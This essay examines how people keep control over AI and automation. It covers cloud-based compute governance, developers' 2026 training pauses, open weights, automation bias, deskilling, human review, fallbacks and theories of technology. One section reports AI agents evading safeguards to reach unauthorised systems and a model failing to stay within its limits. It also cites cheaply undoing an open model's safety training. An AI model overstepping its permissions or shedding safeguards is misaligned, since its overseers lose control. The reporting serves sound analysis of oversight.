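*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggests that governments also regulate AI through the companies that rent out computing power. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, which few developers own. Cloud companies already know roughly how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. The paper says these companies could protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check that customers follow the rules, and in some cases enforce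 the rules by cutting a customer off. Because a few companies provide most cloud computing, an outage at one can affect many users, but regulators also have fewer companies to deal with.

This approach has gaps. A bill shows how much computing a customer bought but not what it was for, and inspecting the work more closely could expose confidential information. A developer can split a job between several clouds or build its own data centre, as the richest increasingly do. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training one, so cloud companies can do little to stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

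### The pauses of 2026

A provider can still hold back a model it hasn't released. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models and said this hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions followed incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents got past safeguards and reached systems they had no permission to use.

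On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November to at least January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

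The pause is partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

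Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. According to the same post, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement in that document could have legal consequences. But this does not show that the delay is long enough or that the company is using it well.

The delays had little effect on existing customers. Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, while its next model was supposedly on hold. The company's managers kept control over a model that did not yet exist, and the public had to take their word for how they used that control. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". So far these developers have done so voluntarily,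 though growing public calls to slow AI development may have influenced their decisions.

### What central control can hold back

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't recall them. Even if it deletes its own copy and publishes a warning, people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them, share them and remove the model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of one of Meta's open models for less than $200, while the model kept its general abilities. A hosted model is safer in this respect, but only as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief would have everything that an open release provides, so Anthropic's concern about security is reasonable.

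How much a provider achieves by keeping a model closed depends on how soon an open model catches up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights. When Epoch compared open and closed models directly in October 2025, it found an average gap of about three months. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. These are estimates of general ability, and the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

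The Fable 5 case suggests that the gap is sometimes zero. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings in Anthropic's tests, and the Chinese company that makes it has released the weights of its Kimi K2 models. An American order could stop Fable 5 but could not remove Kimi from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

A delay of several months can still help a great deal. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, giving it to the grid companies first lets them repair some of the flaws before attackers have a similar tool. This helps only if the defenders use the time. A head start would have done little for the French shops, which left published fixes uninstalled for months.

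Structured access is therefore most useful for new and dangerous abilities that open models do not yet have. For ordinary work such as writing the hospital's letters, continuity matters more, and the hospital has little reason to depend entirely on a provider's judgement. The hospital could use a hosted model every day and keep a smaller open one on its own machines. A second hosted provider would protect it from the first provider's decisions, but if the hospital is in Britain and both providers are American, they might both have to obey the same order from the US government.

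The open fallback model would probably write worse letters. The hospital would also have to test it regularly on real notes, because instructions written for one model may not work with another.

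## People as supervisors: attention, skill and manual fallback

A hospital that keeps a spare model still needs somebody to notice when the main one goes wrong and take over. Organisations often give this job to the people who did the work before it was automated. According to the fourth premise of the argument that control is weakening, these people gradually lose the skill and the means to do it.

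### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic account of this problem, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators then take over mainly when something has gone wrong and the usual responses may not work. They need more skill than usual at that point, but have had less practice.

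An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting and correcting, so the process swings above and below the target. After years of only watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator can lose this skill and perform like a beginner. If the process starts to swing after she takes over, she may not know whether the equipment is faulty or she has misjudged a correction.

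She also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is well advanced. Suppose a cold room slowly leaks refrigerant. The controller keeps the temperature at 2 degrees by running the compressor a little longer each week, so the display looks normal until the compressor can no longer keep up.

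Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

She also found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) develops this point, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a defect, although procedures and automation rarely work unless people adapt them.

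### Inattention

According to the experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

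For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' minds were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time when the autopilot was on, but 7 per cent when they steered by hand using the basic instruments. The pilots knew researchers were watching, so their minds may wander more on an ordinary flight.

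### Undue trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite having better information.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People using it noticed only about 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for people who had only the instruments. The computer users also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

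All 80 volunteers were students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Professional pilots also made both kinds of error in a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change the results. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

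A later experiment by Skitka and colleagues tested two common remedies. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and two-person crews missed as many problems as people working alone.

Alberdi (2009) warns that such errors have several causes, so calling them all "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. For example, a radiologist who looks first at the spots a computer has marked may have less time for the rest of the scan even if she distrusts the marks, and telling her to be more sceptical would not give her more time.

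Experiments with AI have found similar effects. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right in 82 per cent of cases when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced were right in 80 per cent and 20 per cent of cases, respectively.

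Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations, and these doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the doctors would have done better alone.

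### Too little time

An attentive and sceptical supervisor can still react too slowly. Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If stopping is difficult but the process can run for several minutes without harm, a person has time to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable. If engineers can't make it reliable and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, so a driver who needs that long to look up, understand the road and take the wheel can't prevent a collision 100 metres ahead.

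In an office, the time people have to check a software's output often depends on management. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, although each refusal officially had a doctor's approval.

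### Do unused skills fade?

Casner's group also tested how well the pilots could fly with less automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Their handling was still fairly good. When they approached the airport area by hand without these aids, they stayed within 300 feet of the assigned altitude in 43 of 48 tests, compared with 47 of 48 on autopilot.

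The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to fly without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one completed the route with no significant error. Some did not descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter show the wrong height, every pilot said something was wrong. But 12 of the 16 still strayed from their altitude, although the cockpit had a working altimeter.

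Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following what the automation does may help pilots keep their navigation skills. But the sample was small, and the researchers had not tested the same pilots before they came to depend on automation, so they could only infer the cause of the weakness they found.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the same doctors before and after they started using AI in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, it was switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study looked at examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.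 The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

All 19 doctors were experienced, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study had no control group of comparable clinics without AI. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Their combined examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

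The examinations that used AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, also less than before the system arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If AI had weakened only the doctors' unaided skill, they should have found adenomas at least as often as before when they used it. Something that affected every examination, such as workload, would explain the lower figure better, but so would a general loss of concentration that the AI only partly made up for.

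Three months is a short time for these doctors to lose a skill they had built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń's group suspects that they became less motivated and focused without the AI. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew about the problem, whereas a real loss of skill would take practice to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas they found, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

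Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study followed doctors for three years and analysed more than 4,700 examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when working without AI. However, the study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. The editorial attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, but every doctor in the Polish study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

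It is therefore uncertain whether AI weakens endoscopists' skills. Both studies could be right if the effect depends on how doctors use the system. Doctors who search the image before looking at the AI's marks get practice and feedback that they would miss if they waited for the marks.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also make a good system worse. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects 6 of these but wrongly overrides about 20 (2 per cent) of the 990 correct decisions. Four of the original errors remain, so the total rises from 10 to about 24.

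More generally, let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of these that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If *e* is 1 per cent and *c* is 60 per cent, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 6 in 990 correct decisions, or about 0.6 per cent. The table shows how changes affect the result.

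| Change | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | 19.8 | 23.8 |
| Reviewer finds every error | 10 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Reviewer spoils only 0.5 per cent | 6 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Reviewer sees only 100 doubtful cases, with 8 of the errors | 4.8 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Second person must confirm each override | 5.4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| System gets 50 decisions wrong instead of 10 | 30 | 19 | 39 |

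Even a reviewer who finds every error would double the total number of errors unless he overrides fewer correct decisions. Limiting review to doubtful cases works better, but only if the system can identify them. The row with a second person assumes she approves 90 per cent of the justified overrides and 10 per cent of the unjustified ones. She has to judge each case independently, because the two-person crews in the flight experiment did no better than people working alone.

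With the original reviewer, the same amount of checking is worthwhile only if the system gets more than about 3.2 per cent of decisions wrong. An organisation that introduced review for a poor system might therefore need to change the review when the system improves. Research on people working with AI fits this pattern. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

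Counting errors equally can be misleading. If the system's 10 errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's 20 are unnecessary second scans, most patients would accept the exchange. The reviewer finds 6 of the cancers and adds 19.8 scans before rounding, so review is worthwhile if a missed cancer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan.

An organisation can only know any of this by measuring its reviewers. It can add cases with known answers to their work, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers who expect planted errors might likewise start to override correct decisions, so the organisation has to measure wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

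### Does required oversight protect anyone?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

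The requirement also shifts blame. If the algorithm wrongly recommends stopping a family's benefits and a clerk approves it, the agency can say that the clerk should have noticed. The managers who bought the system and the company that built it may escape responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the clerk's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This falls short of meaningful human control because the agency traces the decision to someone who does not understand the system well enough to answer for it.

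Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions that the person in charge must meet for oversight to succeed. She must have the power to change what the system does, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, enough control over her own actions, and intentions that suit the role. The clerk would need the right to reverse the decision, access to the family's file, time to concentrate, and a manager who does not punish her for slowing things down.

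This reply shows that failure is not inevitable, but it does not answer Green's criticism, because a law can require oversight without providing any of these conditions. An agency that measured its reviewers' mistakes and published the results could satisfy both sides, but for some decisions the mistakes cannot be measured. When a judge follows an algorithm's advice and keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Green's objection is strongest in such cases, because the agency cannot show that review reduces errors.

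### Stopping without a fallback

None of Sterz's conditions covers what happens after the overseer stops the system. A hospital director may have the right to switch off an AI system that sorts urgent scans. But if the hospital no longer has enough radiologists to sort them without it, switching it off may harm more patients than leaving it on, so she will probably keep it running even when she has good reason to distrust it.

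On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to stop the attack from spreading. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, cancelled many appointments and interrupted some radiotherapy. The HSE took about four months to restore the systems almost completely.

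Switching the systems off was probably right, because leaving them on could have let the attackers do more damage. Staff could keep urgent care going on paper, as parts of the NHS did during the November 2026 email outage, but paper could not replace everything the computers did. A radiotherapy machine needs a digital treatment plan, and a nurse with a paper chart can't call up a scan from another hospital.

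A slow fallback also creates a backlog. Suppose a laboratory normally processes 1,000 samples a day but can process only 300 by hand. After a five-day failure, 3,500 samples are waiting. If the laboratory can then process 1,100 a day while 1,000 new ones arrive, it needs another 35 days to catch up. A hospital that plans only for the failure itself will be unprepared for this recovery period.

Such problems can go unnoticed until somebody tries out the plan. The Swedish city of Helsingborg is testing how its public services would cope with a complete digital shutdown, according to Linåker's *Why Europe wants to end its dangerous reliance on US internet technology*. Lund University describes the project as a pilot in which the city decides which work has priority and tests how that work functions without digital systems. A school kitchen, for example, can cook without the internet, but the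 cook may not know which children have allergies if the list is on a server. A printed list would solve this if somebody kept it up to date.

Helsingborg's project shows how a city can look for such gaps, but not yet whether the city's fallbacks work. Norway offers some evidence that rehearsals have lasting effects. Ransomware forced the municipality of Østre Toten back to pen, paper and fax in January 2021, according to Digi.no's *Derfor må kommuner øve mer på cyberangrep*. Researchers later interviewed staff from four other municipalities that had taken part in a realistic cyberattack exercise a year earlier. The municipalities had revised their plans, and two had created new roles to connect their IT staff with their crisis managers. Several participants had also changed their minds about which systems were most important. But the staff were describing their own progress, and nobody had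 tested whether they would handle a real attack better.

Fallbacks can fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. A hospital that plans to telephone its laboratory when email fails needs a working telephone network. Swedish mobile masts usually have only three hours of battery power, according to Dagens PS's *12 000 svenskar kan rädda krisen*. The town of Gnesta is therefore working with radio amateurs on a way to send email by radio without an internet connection, and plans to test it in a large exercise.

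The public also has to know what to do when networks fail. In October 2026, Norway held a national exercise on living without mobile networks or the internet. TVN24's *Brak telefonów i internetu. Ogólnokrajowa akcja* reports that, in a survey by the country's civil protection agency, only three in ten residents knew where to go for information in such a crisis.

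## Technology as a tool and technology as an autonomous force

A town that practices living without the internet assumes its residents can still decide how much to depend on it. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether people have this choice. Some think they do because technology is a tool, only a means, while others see it as an autonomous force that people mostly adapt to.

### Two questions and four positions

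The philosopher Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, sorts the main theories by whether they treat technology as neutral or as carrying values of its own, and by whether they hold that people control its development or that it is autonomous. If technology were autonomous, people would still invent and build every device, but they would not be free to choose the next step, like a chess player with only one legal move.

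| | People control its development | Its development is autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| Technology carries values | Critical theory | Substantivism |

Instrumentalism is the view that technology is a tool, while determinism and substantivism are both versions of the view that it is an autonomous force. Feenberg's own position, critical theory, combines elements of both views.

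Determinists, in Feenberg's sense, think that technological progress drives history. In their view, technology serves needs that everyone shares, such as food and shelter, and extends abilities that everyone has, as a car extends the legs. Society then reorganises to make use of each advance. They are usually hopeful, and Feenberg counts Karl Marx among them.

Substantivists think that technology brings a way of life with it. Feenberg explains this by contrasting money, which people with different ideas of a good life can all use, with religion, which commits its followers to one such idea. Substantivists think technology is more like religion, because a society that adopts technology ends up pursuing efficiency and power, whatever it wanted the technology for. They usually regard this as a disaster, though a belief in autonomous technology can go with hope as well as fear.

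Japan's Meiji government treated technology as a tool in the late nineteenth century. It imported Western technology to strengthen the country and expected traditional values to survive. The technology soon seemed to undermine those values, as a determinist would predict. But Feenberg adds that people still dispute how distinctive Japan has remained, so the case does not settle which view is right.

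People disagree partly because they mean different things by "technology". Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, observes that instrumentalists tend to discuss single artefacts and determinists large systems. Someone using a hammer guides every blow, but a power grid has thousands of operators and millions of users, so it is much harder to say whose purpose it serves.

Swer also warns that hardly anyone defends determinism in the strict sense, which holds that the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one future for society. Refuting that view proves little, because most thinkers called determinists claim only that technology does much to shape or limit social change, which is compatible with people making choices. Some of them are determinists about certain technologies and instrumentalists about others.

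### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Many people take the tool view for granted, but few philosophers argue for it in print. Heyndels, who has looked for explicit defences, names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. The title of Pitt's 2014 paper comes from the American slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

Pitt starts from the pragmatist idea that a value is something that moves a person to act. A bridge has no motives, so it has no values. If it did contain values, an inspector should be able to find them, but she will find only stone, steel and a certain clearance above the road.

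On Pitt's account, every decision people make when building a bridge involves their values. The architect may want it to look old, the treasurer may want to keep it cheap, and the mayor may want to open it before an election. With so many people contributing, it is unclear whose values the bridge itself would contain. Historians may learn from letters and minutes what each person wanted, but this would be knowledge about the people rather than the bridge.

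Feenberg could answer the inspector that a 1,000-yen note is money even though no chemical test can find what makes it so. Artefacts might carry values in a similar way, as social facts. Pitt could reply that the note is money only because people accept it, so the value is still in people. The dispute about where values are located may therefore have no practical consequences.

Pitt's point about responsibility matters in practice because blaming an artefact lets people avoid answering for their decisions. An agency that blames "the system" for stopping a family's benefits shields its managers as effectively as one that blames the clerk.

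According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the neutrality thesis also seems to absolve inventors of the harm their creations do, since everything depends on the user. Pitt's own argument doesn't excuse inventors, because they are people too and their decisions involve values, but the popular form of the tool view does, because it concerns only the user.

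That popular form is also hard to apply to equipment that a provider manages, because the equipment may be the tool of somebody other than the person holding it. For example, a shop manager and a technician in another town both use the same cold-room controller, and a tractor with a repair lock is Deere's tool as well as the farmer's.

Finally, a technology can have large effects even if it contains no values. According to the IEET essay, guns make it much more likely that people will be killed in a particular way. Someone can agree with Pitt that a gun has no values and still expect an angry man to do more damage with one than without. If Pitt's argument succeeds, it shows that values belong to people, but not that a technology's effects depend only on who uses it. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a technology needs to know about those effects.

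### Winner's reply

The best-known answer to the tool view is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argued that technologies can be political in two ways. A design can settle a dispute in a community, or a technology can require, or at least favour, a certain form of authority.

His examples of the first include Cyrus McCormick's harvesting-machine factory in Chicago. In the 1880s McCormick installed expensive new moulding machines there that unskilled workers could operate. The castings were worse and cost more than before. According to the account Winner follows, McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised the union, and he abandoned the machines after about three years, once the union was gone.

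A technology can favor one group over another without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut the cost of picking, but each machine cost more than 50,000 dollars and paid off only on a large farm. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. He found no conspiracy against small farmers or farm workers. The researchers worked on a problem that suited large growers, and the machine gave those growers a further advantage.

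Winner would agree with a defender of the tool view that people made all these decisions, but he claims they made them when they chose the design. By the time the harvester was available, small growers could no longer afford one, so they could not choose how to use it, and their good intentions towards their workers made little difference.

Winner uses an argument from Friedrich Engels to illustrate technologies that require a form of authority. Engels argued in the 1870s that a cotton mill needs strict discipline whoever owns it, because the workers have to keep time with the steam engine. Winner's clearest modern example is the atomic bomb. He argues that even a democracy has to guard such a weapon under a rigid chain of command for as long as it exists.

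Few cases are that clear, so Winner distinguishes what a technology strictly requires from what merely suits it. Solar power doesn't require a democratic society, since a dictatorship can build solar farms too, but people often say it suits one because households can own the panels. Winner also separates the running of a system from the society around it, since a reactor may need strict discipline in its control room without making the rest of the country less free.

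Winner was also wary of managers who call their own authority a technical necessity. One way to test such a claim is to look for the same kind of technology under a different form of organisation. On the aircraft carriers that La Porte and Consolini studied, for example, rank mattered least when the work was most intense, although one might expect such dangerous work to need strict hierarchy most at those times.

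### The dispute over the low bridges

Winner's most famous and most disputed example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and roads between the 1920s and the 1970s, put up about 200 of them. Winner wrote that Moses had made them too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people, who often had no car, away from places such as Jones Beach. Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

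*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) found that the claim about Moses's motive rested on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said that Moses gave the order. The other interviewee, a planner, had measured some bridges decades later and drawn his own conclusion about the motive.

Joerges also offers an innocent explanation for the low bridges. American parkways were generally closed to buses and lorries, so raising the bridges would have cost a great deal and helped nobody. People without cars could use Long Island's railway and its many ordinary roads. He adds that writers had retold Winner's story so loosely that in one version Winner discovers the bridges himself.

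Later measurements favour Caro. Campanella (2017) revisited the question with measurements in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes the results for 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 20 on three other parkways of the time. The average clearance was 2.73 metres on Moses's road and 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others. A rule keeping buses off all parkways would not by itself explain why his bridges were lower.

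Shapiro's explanation to Caro was that Moses expected someone to lift the ban on buses one day and knew that a law is easier to change than a bridge. This fits the measurements, but it is one man's recollection of events some forty years earlier. The bridges' height cannot show what Moses was thinking, and he did provide for buses at another beach, Jacob Riis Park. In 2021 the Washington Post's fact checker found reputable sources on both sides, according to *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Brasuell, 2021).

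The bridges' effect is also doubtful. Joerges notes that black visitors could reach the beaches by other routes and that Jones Beach stayed largely white for reasons other than the bridges. He concedes that Moses blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, which may have mattered more than the bridges.

Winner's general argument does not depend on the Moses case. A low bridge stops a tall bus whatever its builder intended, and the tomato harvester drove out small growers without anyone intending it. But the Moses case is a good reason to check both motive and effect before calling a design political.

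### Ellul and the most efficient method

Winner wrote about particular machines, but the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote more broadly about *la technique* in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used the term for all the methods that people have worked out rationally to be as efficient as possible. It includes machines, accounting, advertising, police work and the training of athletes. He attributed several characteristics to modern technique, and his argument that it is autonomous depends mostly on three of them.

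Ellul argues that the choice of method becomes automatic. Once people can measure the results of two methods, they take the more efficient one, and Ellul doubts that this is really a choice. A surgeon who can save a patient only with a new operation does not consider using the old one. A manager who chooses a less efficient method loses to competitors who use the more efficient one.

Technique also grows by itself, which Ellul called self-augmentation. Countless people make small improvements without any overall plan, and a discovery in one field makes others possible elsewhere. The problems technique causes also create demand for more technique. For example, companies installed CrowdStrike's security software to protect against cyberattacks, then needed technicians to repair the damage from its faulty update.

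The third characteristic is autonomy in a narrower sense, meaning that people judge a technique by whether it works and treat moral objections as irrelevant to that judgment. In one of Ellul's examples, the police have to watch everyone to be sure of catching every criminal. A force that aims only to be more effective will therefore extend its surveillance to innocent people, even if no one wants a surveillance state.

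Ellul's claim that the most efficient method is chosen automatically holds only if everyone agrees on how to measure efficiency. Engineers choosing between shared and partitioned servers, for example, can't say which design is more efficient until somebody decides whether small or large failures matter more. Ellul could answer that companies and governments settle on one measure, usually cost, and then forget that they chose it. This is plausible, but organisations can change that habit.

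Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He wrote in the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society* that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities, and that widespread awareness of the danger might change the outcome. But the book offers no programme for changing it, and it treats state planning as one more technique. A reader could conclude that any attempt to control technology would only add to it.

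### Heidegger and the correct definition

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger accepted the tool view's definition of technology as a means to an end and a human activity. He considered it as correct for a power station as for a hand tool, but thought a correct definition could still miss what is essential.

For Heidegger, the essence of technology is how things appear to people who live with it. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, but a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine makes the river appear as a supplier of water pressure for producing energy on demand. He called things seen this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock held ready for use. A forest becomes timber for the paper industry, and the forester, even if he walks the same paths as his grandfather, becomes part of the industry's supply chain.

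People can come to see each other in the same way. Heidegger noticed that his contemporaries already spoke of human resources and of a clinic's supply of patients. Even a kind and competent doctor may work in a hospital that counts patients as throughput. A better machine or a better-behaved user won't change that.

For Heidegger, improving our control over technology is no solution, because the urge to control everything is what he wants to explain. In Feenberg's summary, we may control the world through technology but not our own obsession with control. In an interview published after his death, Heidegger said that only a god could save us. Yet he also rejected the idea of a fate that compels people, and hoped that reflection and art might open another way of seeing.

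Feenberg objects that Heidegger's view of mankind is too abstract to distinguish efficient weapons from efficient medicines. A theory that fits both equally well doesn't help a government that has to permit one and restrict the other. Heidegger might reply that he never meant to help governments, but his argument is still a useful warning about what a definition of control can leave out. A ministry could meet every condition in that definition, with full control over its hospitals, and use that control to treat patients as stock.

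### Adjusting ends to means

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), published three years before his essay on artefacts, Winner takes much from Ellul but asks more concretely how people could lose control of things they have built. The book's central idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to write letters that help patients understand their treatment. Understanding is hard to measure, but the software counts letters. After a year the hospital sets a target for letters sent, and the department that runs the system asks for a larger model to meet it. The staff still use a tool to reach a goal, as the tool view describes, but the goal now comes from what the tool can do.

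Winner thought this was most likely in large systems whose owners have invested too much to let them stand idle. These owners try to control their markets and influence their regulators. If they complete their original task, they look for a new one that suits their equipment. They may also promote the needs they serve, or point to a crisis that only a larger system can solve. Ordinary managers defending their budgets can produce all of this behaviour without technology having a will of its own.

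Ellul describes technique as a single phenomenon with the same characteristics everywhere, while Winner examines particular systems and thinks that people could have built them differently. He says people usually fail to do so because they don't notice that they are making a choice. He compares them to sleepwalkers, which implies that they could become aware of the choice.

Winner also proposed that people deliberately disconnect a system for a while to find out how far they depend on it and whether they want it back in the same form. He called this method Luddism, after the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, though he did not want to break any himself. Helsingborg's trial of public services without computers is similar, but the city wants to be able to survive a shutdown, not to question whether it needs the systems.

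### Competition as a mechanism

Ellul and Winner both describe people who keep adopting technology they might have refused, but neither fully explains why no society stops. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation he called military-economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015).

Some technologies make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that don't adopt such a technology may lose territory, trade or influence to those that do, and others adopt it to avoid those losses. Over time, most surviving societies use it, even if every one of them would have preferred a world without it.

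This effect can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of the world's economy belongs to countries that adopt a technology and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the rest refuse it and grow by 1 per cent. Even if no country changes its mind or attacks another, the adopters will have 44 per cent of the world's economy after a century and 85 per cent after two. If the countries that refuse feel threatened and start to copy the adopters, the change will be much quicker.

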